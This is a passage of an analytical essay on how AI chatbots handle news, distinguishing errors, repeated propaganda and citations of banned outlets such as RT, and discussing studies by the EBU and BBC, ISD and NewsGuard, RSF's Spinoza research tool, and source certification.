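Critics of chatbots often fail to distinguish between errors, propaganda and access to banned outlets. A chatbot makes an error if it gets a date wrong or credits a quotation to the wrong newspaper. It repeats propaganda if it presents a government's false claim as fact. It gives access to a banned outlet if it cites or links to one, such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster that the EU banned in March 2022. An accurate answer that describes RT as Russian state media can still give this access.

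The largest test of errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini had the worst result at 76%, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

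The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing as well as inaccurate ones, so it does not mean that almost half were false. The journalists found major problems of accuracy in 20% of the answers and serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading credits, in 31%. They had asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which added a requirement that the assistants could fail to meet. The journalists also work for organisations that compete with chatbots for the public's attention.

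They also did not check human journalism in the same way. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people quoted or named in American newspaper stories to check those stories, and they found errors in 61%. Many of the errors were minor or matters of opinion, so the two figures are not comparable, but the press that chatbots are replacing also makes mistakes.

Errors can also harm the outlet whose name appears on them. In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarised news alerts showed iPhone users a false report, under the BBC's name, of a murder suspect's suicide. RSF asked Apple to withdraw the feature, and Berthier welcomed its suspension a month later.

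ISD's *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media* gives the most useful figures on banned outlets. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in 2025 with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. In 18% of the answers, the chatbots cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. The share was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions written to draw out pro-Russian material. A citation does not show that the chatbot endorsed the claim, and someone who asks what Russian television tells its viewers needs such sources. It is also legally unsettled whether a chatbot that summarises RT breaks the EU ban.

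NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims, including Russian propaganda. In August 2025 it tested ten major chatbots on ten such claims, using neutral, leading and malicious questions. The chatbots repeated the falsehood 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

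Newer models did better on the BBC's questions. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in its first test, published in February 2025, and in 37% in the later joint study. Newer models did worse on NewsGuard's test, at least partly because chatbots with web search stopped refusing to answer. Companies have since replaced the models these researchers tested, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots of December 2026.

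Grimonpont's explanation also fits these failures less well than it fits angry posts. A chatbot can misdate a pope's death or cite RT even if nobody designed it to hold attention. Commercial pressure may still play a part, since customers prefer chatbots that answer over ones that decline, and companies gain by releasing products before they are reliable.

### A newsroom's own AI tool

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) does not oppose AI in journalism. It built a tool called Spinoza with the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, which represents nearly 300 French news outlets, and 120 of them took part in the project. In RSF's *SpinozAI*, Bruttin presents the project as a middle path between negotiating with technology companies and refusing to try AI at all.

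Spinoza helps journalists research climate change. A journalist types a question, and the tool rewrites it to suit each of its databases. For example, it turns "How can we limit ice melt?" into a question about regulation when searching legal texts. It then finds relevant passages, summarises those from each database separately and combines the summaries. The journalist can read every stage and open the sources. Spinoza has no memory of earlier questions and does not write text for publication.

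These choices address several of the problems above. Publishers select the articles, the developers do not train the model on them, and an outlet can withdraw. But the tool is for professionals who are supposed to check its sources, so we would learn little from its success about chatbots for the general public. Comparing it with ChatGPT on the same questions would be a better test of its accuracy than newsrooms' involvement in its design.

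The first prototype also ran on GPT-3.5, a model made by OpenAI, although RSF wants journalists to regain "technological sovereignty" and depend less on such companies. The choice still supports Grimonpont's view that the goal matters more than the technology, because the same model could power a public chatbot or a research tool whose sources journalists had chosen.

Journalists seem to want such tools but to distrust the general ones. Of 281 journalists in France who answered RSF's questionnaire, 45% already used generative AI at work and 93% planned to, but 69% did not trust chatbots to provide reliable information. They favoured AI for translation, transcripts and summaries, but were very reluctant to use it to write articles or check facts. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so these shares may not hold for the whole profession.

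### Who counts as a reliable source

RSF wants chatbots to give more prominence to outlets that meet standards such as its Journalism Trust Initiative. This could favour established media. To become certified, an outlet has to document its procedures and pay an outside auditor, which is easier for a national newspaper than for a local site with two reporters. Journalists in exile may have good reasons not to publish their names or addresses.

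Reporters Without Borders made much the same objection to OpenAI's deals with Le Monde and Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild. It feared that such deals would help large outlets reach ChatGPT's users and shrink the audience of small ones. Certification is fairer in that any newsroom that meets the standard can apply, whereas OpenAI chooses its partners. But small outlets would still need help with the cost, and a new site could do honest work for months before an auditor approved it. A chatbot that preferred certified sources might never mention the site during those months.
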